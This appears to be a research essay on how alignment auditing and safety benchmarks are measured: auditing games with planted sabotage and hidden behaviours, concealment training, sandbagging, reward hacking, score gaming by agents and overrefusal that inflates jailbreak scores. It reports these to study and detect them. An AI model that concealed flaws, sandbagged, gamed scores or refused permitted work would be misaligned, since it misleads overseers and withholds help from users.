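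However, planting flaws makes precision harder to measure. A model organism keeps any flaws it had before the experimenters modified it, so an auditor who correctly reports one of those will seem to be wrong. Experimenters can partly fix this by including some models with no planted flaw and counting how often the auditor reports a flaw in them.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) created models with known answers to test the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. A human auditor, helped by an AI agent, classified all five correctly within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. But with only two harmless models,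 an auditor who wrongly flags half of all harmless models would still have a 25% chance of classifying both correctly.

The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. The agent had generated about 2,100 transcripts per audit and nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but the averages hid this evidence because all five models also misbehaved in other ways. The human found the evidence by reading the worst-scoring transcripts. Anthropic would have learned much less about its audit if the game had recorded only whether the auditor won.

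### Marks's metric and 56 test models

Marks's proposal to use an auditing agent's success rate as the metric for the whole field would change how researchers test their tools. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* uses the example of *model diffing*, the study of how two models differ. Researchers usually test a diffing method by applying it to a pair of models and judging whether the differences it reports look right. Under Marks's proposal, they would give the method to an agent and measure whether it helps the agent discover, say, that training on insecure code has made a model broadly misaligned.

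Marks makes the same suggestion for methods that disturb a model's activations, for instance with random noise, in the hope that the model will reveal something it normally suppresses. Each method's inventors built their own evaluation, so nobody can compare the results. He says that a clear gain in an agent's success rate would probably persuade him and his colleagues to use such a method on real models before release.

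The proposal lacked test models in 2025. *AuditBench* supplied 56 the next year, all made from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. They cover 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

In *AuditBench*, researchers planted each behaviour in four ways. They trained the model either on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on 40,000 documents that described it. Then they trained it not to confess, either by giving it evasive answers to imitate or by doing that and also marking its confessions as wrong. The second method worked better. The paper reports that models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of tests before any training against confessing, and in about 2% after the second method.

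The investigator is a small Claude model that can always chat with its target and may get one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them describes the planted behaviour. This measures recall, since nine of the guesses can be wrong without penalty. The researchers tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, so most of the models in the test were new to the tools. This is a clear improvement on developing and testing with a single model.

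| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside a chat, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words the agent supplies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
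| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools get nearly all their benefit from the helper model. Without the helper, agents offered the text-completion tool did not use the tool at all in two thirds of their runs. Some agents had good evidence but couldn't interpret it. For example, one of the planted behaviours is to write code that passes its tests by hard-coding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder showed the agent latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

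Marks's metric therefore measures a tool together with the agent's skill at using it. This is reasonable if agents are going to do the audits, and AuditBench adds that the gap may narrow as agents improve. The metric is less informative about people. Ryan Greenblatt makes this point in the comments on Marks's post, suggesting that a tool might greatly help an agent by saving it effort, while a person could get the same result by trying a bit harder.

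The ranking of tools also depends on how the researchers planted the flaw. The average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned the flaw from documents and had weaker concealment training, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned it from conversations and had stronger concealment training. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with ordinary chat, and the best tool added only 2.1 points. A researcher who had tested only the easiest group would have recommended tools that do almost nothing for the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more like the models that developers will need to audit.

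### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

Greenblatt doubts that the test models are realistic enough, partly because current models are bad at keeping secrets. Simply provoking them works well, but he doesn't expect that to work on the systems he fears. Marks shares some of this worry and writes that it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence of progress in auditing came from model organisms.

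Some evidence supports the concern. Marks concedes that the model in the original game was less coherent than a realistic one, because it had gone through so much odd training, and that it was sometimes confused about what a reward model is. The replication by Sheshadri and colleagues used the same documents but a different base model and a simpler training method. Asking the model to continue a third-person description of "the assistant" revealed something about the biases in 11.4% of samples in the original, but the rate was close to zero in the replication. A tool can therefore work on one model but not on another trained to have the same flaw.

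A failed audit can be just as hard to interpret. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could recognise *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately does worse than it can. The auditors examined five models and could not reliably tell which ones underperformed under certain conditions. This could mean that sandbagging is very hard to detect. But the paper also acknowledges that the models made to sandbag were probably too similar to harmless models that nobody had pushed to do their best, and that they may not have thought of themselves as sandbagging.

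Researchers could at least check more of a model organism's properties before relying on it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model organism must reliably show the planted behaviour and remain about as capable as the model it came from. Its survey of earlier work lists the original auditing game as reporting how often the behaviour appeared, but not as measuring general ability or how natural the model's reasoning and activations remained.

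Another approach starts from behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, had an agent look for unexpected behaviour in ordinary models and then edit the prompts to find its cause. The results of these edits are the answer key. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted these results no better than agents that had only read the transcript. This approach gives ground truth for the causes of behaviours that someone has already noticed. It can't supply the total number of behaviours needed to calculate recall, because those the agent overlooked never enter the test.

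The most serious objection to Marks's metric seems to be that planted flaws may not be realistic, and building more model organisms of the same kind won't resolve it. Evidence that tools that do well on planted flaws also find natural ones would help, but getting it requires known answers from another source.

### Near 0%, near 100%, and expensive

Fabien Roger raises an objection that is easier to check: most techniques will score close to 0% or 100% on any given model organism. He thinks progress in auditing will come from separate tricks that each solve one part of the problem, unlike in capabilities, where many small improvements add up. He would rather see people build models on which existing methods realistically get 0%, then find techniques that get close to 100%.

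AuditBench contains examples of this pattern. On one group of models that argue against AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with the best tools. Other results are less extreme. With Petri's transcripts, the agent's success rate rose from 17 to 41 out of 64 on models that defer to users, but fell from 60 to 37 on models with strong views on animal welfare. Each of those totals combines four models, so the results for individual models might also be extreme.

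If Roger is mostly right, the metric is still usable but less precise than it seems. AuditBench has 16 runs on each of 56 models, or 896 per tool. If those runs were independent, the standard error of a 58% success rate would be about 1.6 points. If all 16 runs on a model tend to come out the same way, there are effectively only 56 observations, and the standard error is about 6.6 points. The best tool's lead of 22.5 points over ordinary chat is still impressive, especially since both were tested on the same models, but a lead of 3 points would mean little. The average also depends on which flaws the designers happened to include, since adding flaws that one technique can uncover raises that technique's score.

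The other obstacle was time. Marks estimates that the first model organism took one person 8 to 12 months of full-time work. Roughly 30% of that went on developing and testing the method of training on synthetic documents. He guessed that he could make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months, so 56 of them would take between 7 and 14 years. AuditBench avoided this by generating its training data automatically and reusing the same four recipes, but its models are simpler. Each has one narrow behaviour that the researchers instilled explicitly. According to the paper, this may make them easier to audit than models whose flaws emerged more diffusely.

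### Hiding the answer from the supervisor

Model organisms help test whether people can find a flaw, but researchers also need to learn how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed practising on tasks where the model knows more than the non-experts supervising it, but experts can still tell whether its answers are right. She called this *sandwiching* because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts only grade the result at the end.

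Medical advice is a natural example. A language model has been trained on far more medical text than most patients have read, and doctors can check its advice. The design also supplies both ends of the gap-closed score. The baseline is the non-experts' score without the model, and the top is the experts' score.

Bowman and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Their participants answered exam questions on specialised subjects, and questions about long texts they had too little time to read properly. They could chat with a model that was often wrong. Even with this simple method, they scored substantially higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided. Anthropic calls the findings a proof of concept, which seems right, since the experiment gave the model no incentive to mislead anyone.

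Later experiments made the model less cooperative. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) had two models argue for opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Other researchers replaced the non-expert humans with weaker models, which is cheaper than recruiting people.

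Sandwiching needs experts who are more reliable than the model, and in some subjects, such as mathematics, they are getting harder to find. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by using judges who hadn't read a story, since anyone can become an expert on a story by reading it. But these judges can learn a lot from a quotation. People supervising a system much more intelligent than themselves would be unable to follow the argument, so a quotation may be little help to them.

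### Waiting for the answer

Marks suggests testing auditing agents on models that have already been released, using the problems that users discovered as the known answers. Examples include the reward hacking of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the sycophancy of the GPT-4o version that OpenAI withdrew. Researchers would need to guard against hindsight. An agent that learned about GPT-4o's sycophancy from news reports might recognise it without finding it through an audit, and people who design tools after an incident tend to design them for that incident.

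Hindsight can make safeguards look much more effective than they are. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a system of AI agents whose developers checked their safeguards against the first 15 incidents. The safeguards that existed before each incident would not have fully prevented it. In 80% of these misses, the problem belonged to a category that nobody had thought to check. The developers report that, with the safeguards added afterwards, the system blocks 87% of repeats. Scoring the current safeguards on old incidents would therefore give a figure close to 87%, although their success rate on the next new problem is likely to be closer to zero.

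Researchers can avoid this by recording the prediction before the answer exists. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A judge model counted how many of these replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the same judge graded replies to real users. For GPT-5.4, the researchers froze their forecasts before looking at those results.

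The forecasts were good on the whole. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several models, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. But comparing the forecasts with the known answers also revealed two weaknesses. The researchers had predicted that their method would beat the assumption that rates hadn't changed since the previous model, and on their main measure it didn't. It did better mainly on behaviours whose rates had shifted a lot.

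The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses a web browser to do sums and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Because they could compare their forecasts with real rates, Williams and colleagues knew to look for the causes of their errors. They simulated GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own release and traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which they can probably fix.

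A company's private data can also be used to check estimates that outsiders make from public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and compared the results with OpenAI's private data. The WildChat estimates were typically off by a factor of about 3, which is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents and tools than for the rest, so outside researchers now know roughly where they can trust the public data.

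These answers are less complete than planted ones. The same judge grades the simulated and real replies, so if it fails to recognise a kind of misbehaviour, it will miss it in both, and the forecast will look accurate. OpenAI also says its simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Researchers still have to plant the flaw themselves when a failure is too rare to show up or too damaging to wait for.

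## Combining several measures into one target

Researchers often have several tests for the same failure, such as sycophancy, and no good reason to rely on any one of them alone. A new training method could improve one result without changing the others, so researchers should decide beforehand what would count as progress. They can combine the results into one number, set minimum scores on some tests while improving the rest, or report each result separately.

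### Averages, geometric means and minimums

Suppose a method has a gap-closed score on each of three tests, from 0 for no improvement to 1 for the best possible. The usual average is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3, and the geometric mean is the cube root of x₁x₂x₃. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.05 average 0.42, but their geometric mean is only 0.26.

| Method | Scores on the three tests | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
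|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Method B comes last by the average and first by the geometric mean. A geometric mean mostly prevents a large gain on one test from making up for no gain on another, as it can with an average, and the quickest way to raise it is usually to improve the weakest score. Raising A's score of 0.05 to 0.15 lifts its geometric mean from 0.26 to 0.38, while raising one of its scores from 0.6 to 0.7 lifts it only to 0.28. Either change raises the average by 0.03.

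If the target is the minimum score, a high score on one measure can't make up for a low score on another. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate long videos, rejects this option because the minimum doesn't change when any dimension other than the worst improves. C does much better than A on two tests and 0.01 worse on the third, yet A has the higher minimum.

All three rules belong to one family, which *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) uses to compare indices of national wellbeing. With equal weights it is

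M = ((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

A power mean with p set to 1 is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. The lower p is, the less a high score on one measure makes up for a low score on another. How much it should make up for depends on what the researcher cares about, so she can't derive the right p from the mathematics alone.

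The geometric mean also has a practical drawback, because it exaggerates small differences near zero. C and D differ by 0.04 on a single test, which could easily be noise, but C scores 0.32 and D scores 0. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use AI, avoids zeros by replacing them with 10⁻⁹. The choice of replacement strongly affects the result. D would score about 0.001 with that floor and 0.20 with a floor of 0.01. The index also suggests computing both kinds of mean, because a large difference between them shows that a good average relies on strong results offsetting a weak one.

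### Minimum standards

Some losses shouldn't be offset by gains on other measures. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that any weighted average can rank a system higher even though it is worse on the one thing that must not fail. If the critical measure has a weight of 0.25, a system that scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else gets 0.75, which beats a system that scores 0.7 throughout. A geometric mean would give the first system 0, but with four equally weighted measures, a system that scores 0.3 on the critical one and 1 on the others gets 0.74 and still beats the system that scores 0.7 throughout.

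The paper advises checking first which systems meet the critical standard, then using the combined score only to rank those that do. Researchers at Arcadia Impact set up one of their experiments this way in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. AI agents tried to teach a model bundles of invented concepts and were scored on accuracy on unseen examples, with a minimum required for the model's coherence.

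### Ten failures and their benchmarks

Chen and colleagues combined a geometric mean with a minimum standard in the largest test so far of whether AI agents can improve several safety measures together. They chose ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception, hallucination, reward hacking, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, and *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing. They measured each failure with three to five scored benchmarks.

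Each benchmark had to have correct labels, provoke the failure itself and run quickly. It also had to differ from the other benchmarks for the same failure in subject, data source, grading or form of interaction, so that the team wouldn't count one thing several times. The jailbreak tests, for example, disguised harmful requests in different ways.

The requirement that the tests differ was fairly weak. All three scored tests of deception were parts of one benchmark, MASK, which checks whether a model's statements under pressure contradict the beliefs it otherwise expresses. Two of the three sycophancy tests also came from the same source.

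The team trained small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For each failure, it chose the qualifying model with the most room to improve, so it studied deception in Gemma-2-2B and social bias in Olmo-3-7B. This is sensible for testing whether a method works, but it means that scoring higher on one failure than another doesn't show that the first is easier to fix.

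Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on a failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, with a literature survey by four other agents. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model and submitted it for scoring, then read the shared leaderboard and tried again. The agents knew the names of the scored benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and nobody told them which benchmark was hidden. A monitor read their code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The score was the geometric mean of the gap-closed scores, so a method that left any benchmark at or below its starting point got zero.

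### The check on general ability

A method also had to pass a check on 300 general knowledge questions, 200 maths problems and 200 instruction-following prompts. It failed if, on any of the three sets, the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

Under this rule, a smaller test is easier to pass because its intervals are wider. A stricter rule would set the largest acceptable loss and require evidence that each method's loss is smaller. For a score near 50%, ruling out a 5-point loss would take about 1,200 prompts per model.

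The winning methods did reduce some capabilities. General knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten methods, but maths scores fell by 5 points for the social bias method and by 10 for the reward hacking method. Instruction following fell for all ten. Each fall could be noise, but a fall in every case is hard to attribute to chance. Anthropic's summary of the study says the fixes did not degrade capabilities, which overstates the result. Of the paper's two versions, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* claims to preserve general capability, while the other more accurately claims to preserve most of it.

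### How much the agents improved

The winning methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. The sycophancy figure depends on the choice of mean. The best method closed 67.7% of the gap on a test of feedback and 33.3% on ELEPHANT, which implies less than 10% on the remaining test. An ordinary average of the three would have been around 36% instead of 26%.

On all ten failures, the method at the top of the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Some hidden benchmarks were more demanding than others. The prompt injection benchmark used a new kind of task, in which the model acts as an agent with tools. The one for power seeking only added games from a benchmark on which the agents were already trying to improve scores.

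For each failure, Chen and colleagues next chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where the gains held. They also ran Petri, an automated auditing tool whose judge scores the worst behaviour in a conversation from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The Petri results are probably the best evidence in the study, because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods.

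For two failures, the team also audited methods from further down the leaderboard. The untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, where lower is safer. A method near the bottom of the leaderboard scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, and methods at the same three positions scored 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. In both cases, nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. With only four audited methods per failure, the researchers can't tell whether progress stops there or slows down. But the deception result shows that a method can have a combined score slightly above zero and still make the model worse.

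After the runs, another monitor checked the records of all 1,601 methods, and the team excluded the 39 (2.4%) with confirmed cheating. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance. The paper reports none of the 39 as a winner.

### Improving one benchmark at a time

To find out whether the agents needed several benchmarks, the researchers had one team of agents improve performance on Open Prompt Injection only. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, which test resistance to attacks from an online game, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. But it closed 69.4% of the gap on the hidden benchmark from the main study, so anyone who tested it only on that benchmark would have concluded that it worked in general.

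A larger experiment on jailbreaks assigned each of three teams of eight agents a different benchmark to improve on. Half the agents on the HarmBench team found a method that closed at least 69.3% of the gap on that benchmark. The equivalent figures were 24.2% for JailbreakBench and 79.2% for StrongREJECT. When the researchers tried each team's best method on three benchmarks not used to develop it, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

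Refusing more requests was an easy way to raise these scores. On StrongREJECT, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for methods that passed. One model that failed the check complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents should by default work on as many benchmarks as possible. They tested this on only two failures, but the result was clear in both.

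### Thirty ideas from human researchers

The study also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The research team implemented each idea, trained the model with three random seeds and scored the results the same way as for the agents' methods.

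The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the six human ideas closed 20% on average. However, the best agent method was only about 20% ahead of the best human idea.

Unlike the people, the agents could see their scores and try again. This matters a lot when failing to improve on one benchmark brings the total to zero, because an agent that scored zero could find out which benchmark was responsible and fix the problem. Every human idea on social bias and reward hacking scored zero. For deception, one participant chose a cautious training method partly because getting worse on any benchmark would bring the total to zero.

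The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods for each failure, which biases it upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Selection alone can't explain a lead as large as the one on sycophancy (26% to 12%), but it could matter where the scores are closer.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people and agents divide the work rather than compete, with people choosing or building the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining what the agents find. In another 30 runs, agents given a human idea to start from did about as well as agents without one. If that result holds up, a researcher's most valuable contribution may be the target itself. This fits the conclusion of Anthropic's April 2026 study of weak-to-strong training that the bottleneck is moving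 towards finding the right metrics.

### All ten failures in one score

The main experiment scored one failure at a time, so a method could reduce deception and make something else worse without lowering its score. Africa and Mani found a similar trade-off in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), where training model organisms to behave consistently reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. The agents' best method for reducing deception was a form of consistency training.

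Chen and colleagues therefore also ran agents for a week on each of two larger models, with Petri scoring ten kinds of harm together. A plain geometric mean was no use here, because the untrained models already did well on most of the ten and a single one without improvement would have made the total zero. The team used

(k/10) × the geometric mean of the k scores that improved.

If nine scores are 0.2 and the tenth is 0, this gives 0.18 instead of 0. But if the tenth score rises to 0.001, it is included in the geometric mean and the total falls to 0.12. In this example, any improvement that closes less than about 7% of the tenth score's gap lowers the total. A score that gets worse also counts the same as one that doesn't change, so the researchers separately rejected any method that made one of the ten significantly worse. They also rejected models that produced gibberish, showed more awareness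 of being tested or refused more harmless requests.

The best accepted methods scored 21.6% on GLM-4-32B and 38.7% on Qwen2.5-72B, and both reduced all ten harms.

In a similar experiment with a production model, Claude Sonnet 5 had to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. These figures cover only the ten failures, and Petri could no longer serve as an independent check because it had supplied the target.

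### Reporting the trade-off

Conflicting measures can also be shown side by side. On GLM-4-32B, the submission with the highest safety score reached 48.0%, more than twice the score of the best accepted submission, and did better on nine of the ten harms. The researchers rejected it for refusing too much. On a scale from 1 (no unjustified refusals) to 10, the untrained model scored 1.01, the accepted submission 1.05 and the rejected one 1.87. Of the 73 submissions that failed a check, 69 failed the one for unjustified refusals.

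The limit kept the agents from winning by refusing. But a reader who sees only the 21.6% can't know that much larger safety gains were possible with some unnecessary refusals. A developer of a chatbot for the general public might accept those refusals, while one who sells to hospitals might not, and a chart of safety against refusal would let both decide.

A chart is less useful to an agent choosing which of two methods to develop further. Reporting each measure separately also makes it easy to emphasise whichever one happened to improve. If one method is at least as good as another on every measure, the measures don't need weighting, but that often isn't the case. The rejected submission, for example, was worse on child safety.

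*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) offers a compromise for evidence about AI models under the EU's code of practice. It combines a safety score s with a capability score c, which it treats as a source of risk, as

s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w,

and lets the user set w. Take a model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60, and another with 70 and 20. The first ranks higher when w is below about 0.27 and the second when it is above. Anyone who publishes a single ranking of these two models has chosen a side of that line, perhaps without noticing.

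### What equal weights assume

Giving every measure the same weight is also a choice. The best accepted submission on GLM-4-32B closed 53.7% of the gap on sexual content and 9.4% on *harmful uplift* (helping users to cause harm), and the formula gives the two equal weight. Someone who mainly worries that a model will help to build a weapon would probably be disappointed by this result, while someone running a website for teenagers might be fairly pleased.

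The number of tests also affects the weighting. If two of three benchmarks measure nearly the same thing, that thing gets two thirds of the weight. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) argues that related benchmarks can add useful measurements but that their combined influence needs to be controlled, and it assigns weights using descriptions of what each one tests. Even the gap-closed score contains a weighting, because it counts cutting a failure rate from 60% to 30% the same as cutting one from 2% to 1%, although the first change prevents thirty times as many failures in the same number of conversations.

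A failure that no benchmark covers has zero weight in the combined target. Anthropic notes that its study didn't measure political bias, and that other failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have built a test. The check on general ability has the same gap, since a method could damage a skill outside knowledge, maths and instruction following and still win. Chen and colleagues propose training a model on the behaviour of earlier generations of AI to predict which failures the next will show, so that researchers can build the missing tests in time.

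## Checking that a score tracks the property it stands for

Carefully weighting the benchmarks in a combined target doesn't help if one of them measures something other than its name suggests. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, has questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Which of them is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that stereotypes men as strong will pick John, but a model that reasons poorly might too. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 models on dozens of benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for a new commercial model.

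*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed a way to judge tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

### Four questions about a test

Construct validity has many textbook subdivisions, but a researcher can get most of the benefit from four questions.

1. *Does the test cover the property as defined?* Answering this requires a written definition. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) warns about tests that cover only the part that is easy to measure. For example, a sycophancy test made up entirely of factual disputes leaves out flattery about a user's poems.
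2. *Does it agree with other measures of the same property?* The researcher can run the same models through two tests and compare the rankings. The usual measure is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
3. *Does it differ from measures of other properties?* If an honesty test ranks models in the same order as a general knowledge test, it may just be another knowledge test.
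4. *Does it predict behaviour outside the test?* Reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders did badly here, because lower error did not make them more useful on practical tasks.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce its score reliably while missing much of what it should cover. Agreement between tests can also mislead, since two honesty tests may agree because both measure general knowledge.

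### How often benchmark designers check

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model cut that to 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers, kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

About 22% of the papers never defined what they were measuring. Nearly half of the definitions in the rest were contested, a common problem for alignment benchmarks that measure properties like "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half offered any evidence of construct validity. Only about 35% compared their benchmark with others for similar properties, and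 only 31% compared it with a more realistic setting.

The way designers collect questions can cause subtler problems. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can handle larger numbers.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their average agreement was only 0.52 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa. Most of the benchmarks tested capabilities, and about 8% tested alignment.

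*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% tested only for known, predefined risks, 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, and 68% used a single exchange with the model. Only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between degrees of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

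A researcher working on a known risk needs a test for that risk, and pass-or-fail grading is reasonable if every failure is about equally bad. These design choices become faults when someone reads the score as a measure of how safe a model is in general.

### From a test score to real use

Yu and colleagues suggest one way to connect a refusal rate to what happens in use:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that are of this kind.

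Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 84.8% of its requests for sexual content. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations, these categories made up 0.05% and 5.93% of requests. Multiplying each category's failure rate by its share of requests gives an estimated exposure of about 1 failure per 100,000 total requests for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content. A 7-fold difference in failure rate therefore becomes a roughly 800-fold difference in estimated exposure. The paper's table prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its inputs. A researcher would need to check the estimate's assumption that real requests are about as hard to refuse as the benchmark's.

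People who build benchmarks are often badly placed to check whether a score tracks the property it stands for. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. Those working in industry said they evaluated their own systems with user logs, user feedback and deliberate attempts to provoke failures rather than with published benchmarks. Developers who had published a benchmark often didn't know whether anybody used it. Five people can't represent a field, but their accounts suggest why so few benchmarks have been compared with real use. The academics who write benchmarks can't see the user logs that companies hold, and the companies don't run the benchmarks.

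### Tests that share a name

Desai and colleagues grouped 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, by what their designers said they measured. They dropped eight that gave unreliable rankings or no longer separated the models, then compared the rankings on the rest. Tests of the same capability, such as reasoning, agreed consistently, but the correlations between safety tests with the same label varied widely. For refusal, bias and the ability to recognise unsafe content, they were often close to zero or negative. A researcher who replaced one refusal benchmark with another could therefore get a completely different ranking.

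Desai and colleagues found that sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. They distinguished three formats: multiple-choice questions, free answers that had to match a key, and free answers graded by a judge model. When they only separated tests graded by a judge model from all the others, sharing a subject no longer predicted agreement. One multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free answers. A second test is therefore better for confirming a result if it uses a different format.

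Weak agreement does not prove that the tests are bad. Doctors score newborn babies on five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, and the total is useful even though the signs need not rise and fall together. "Bias" may also be a collection of separate parts, so two good bias tests could disagree because they measure different parts. Designers should specify in their definitions whether a property's parts are expected to vary together, but many don't.

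### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. If they don't, a company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

They first gave each model a single capability score. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same mean and spread. Call this table B, with a row for each model. Principal component analysis then found PC₁, the direction along which the models differed most, and model i's capability score was

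(B · PC₁)ᵢ.

This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the table. Finally, they calculated Spearman's correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, with signs set so that a higher safety score meant safer.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
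| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability or to the amount of computing used in training. Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers should report every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability and concentrate on problems that greater capability alone won't solve.

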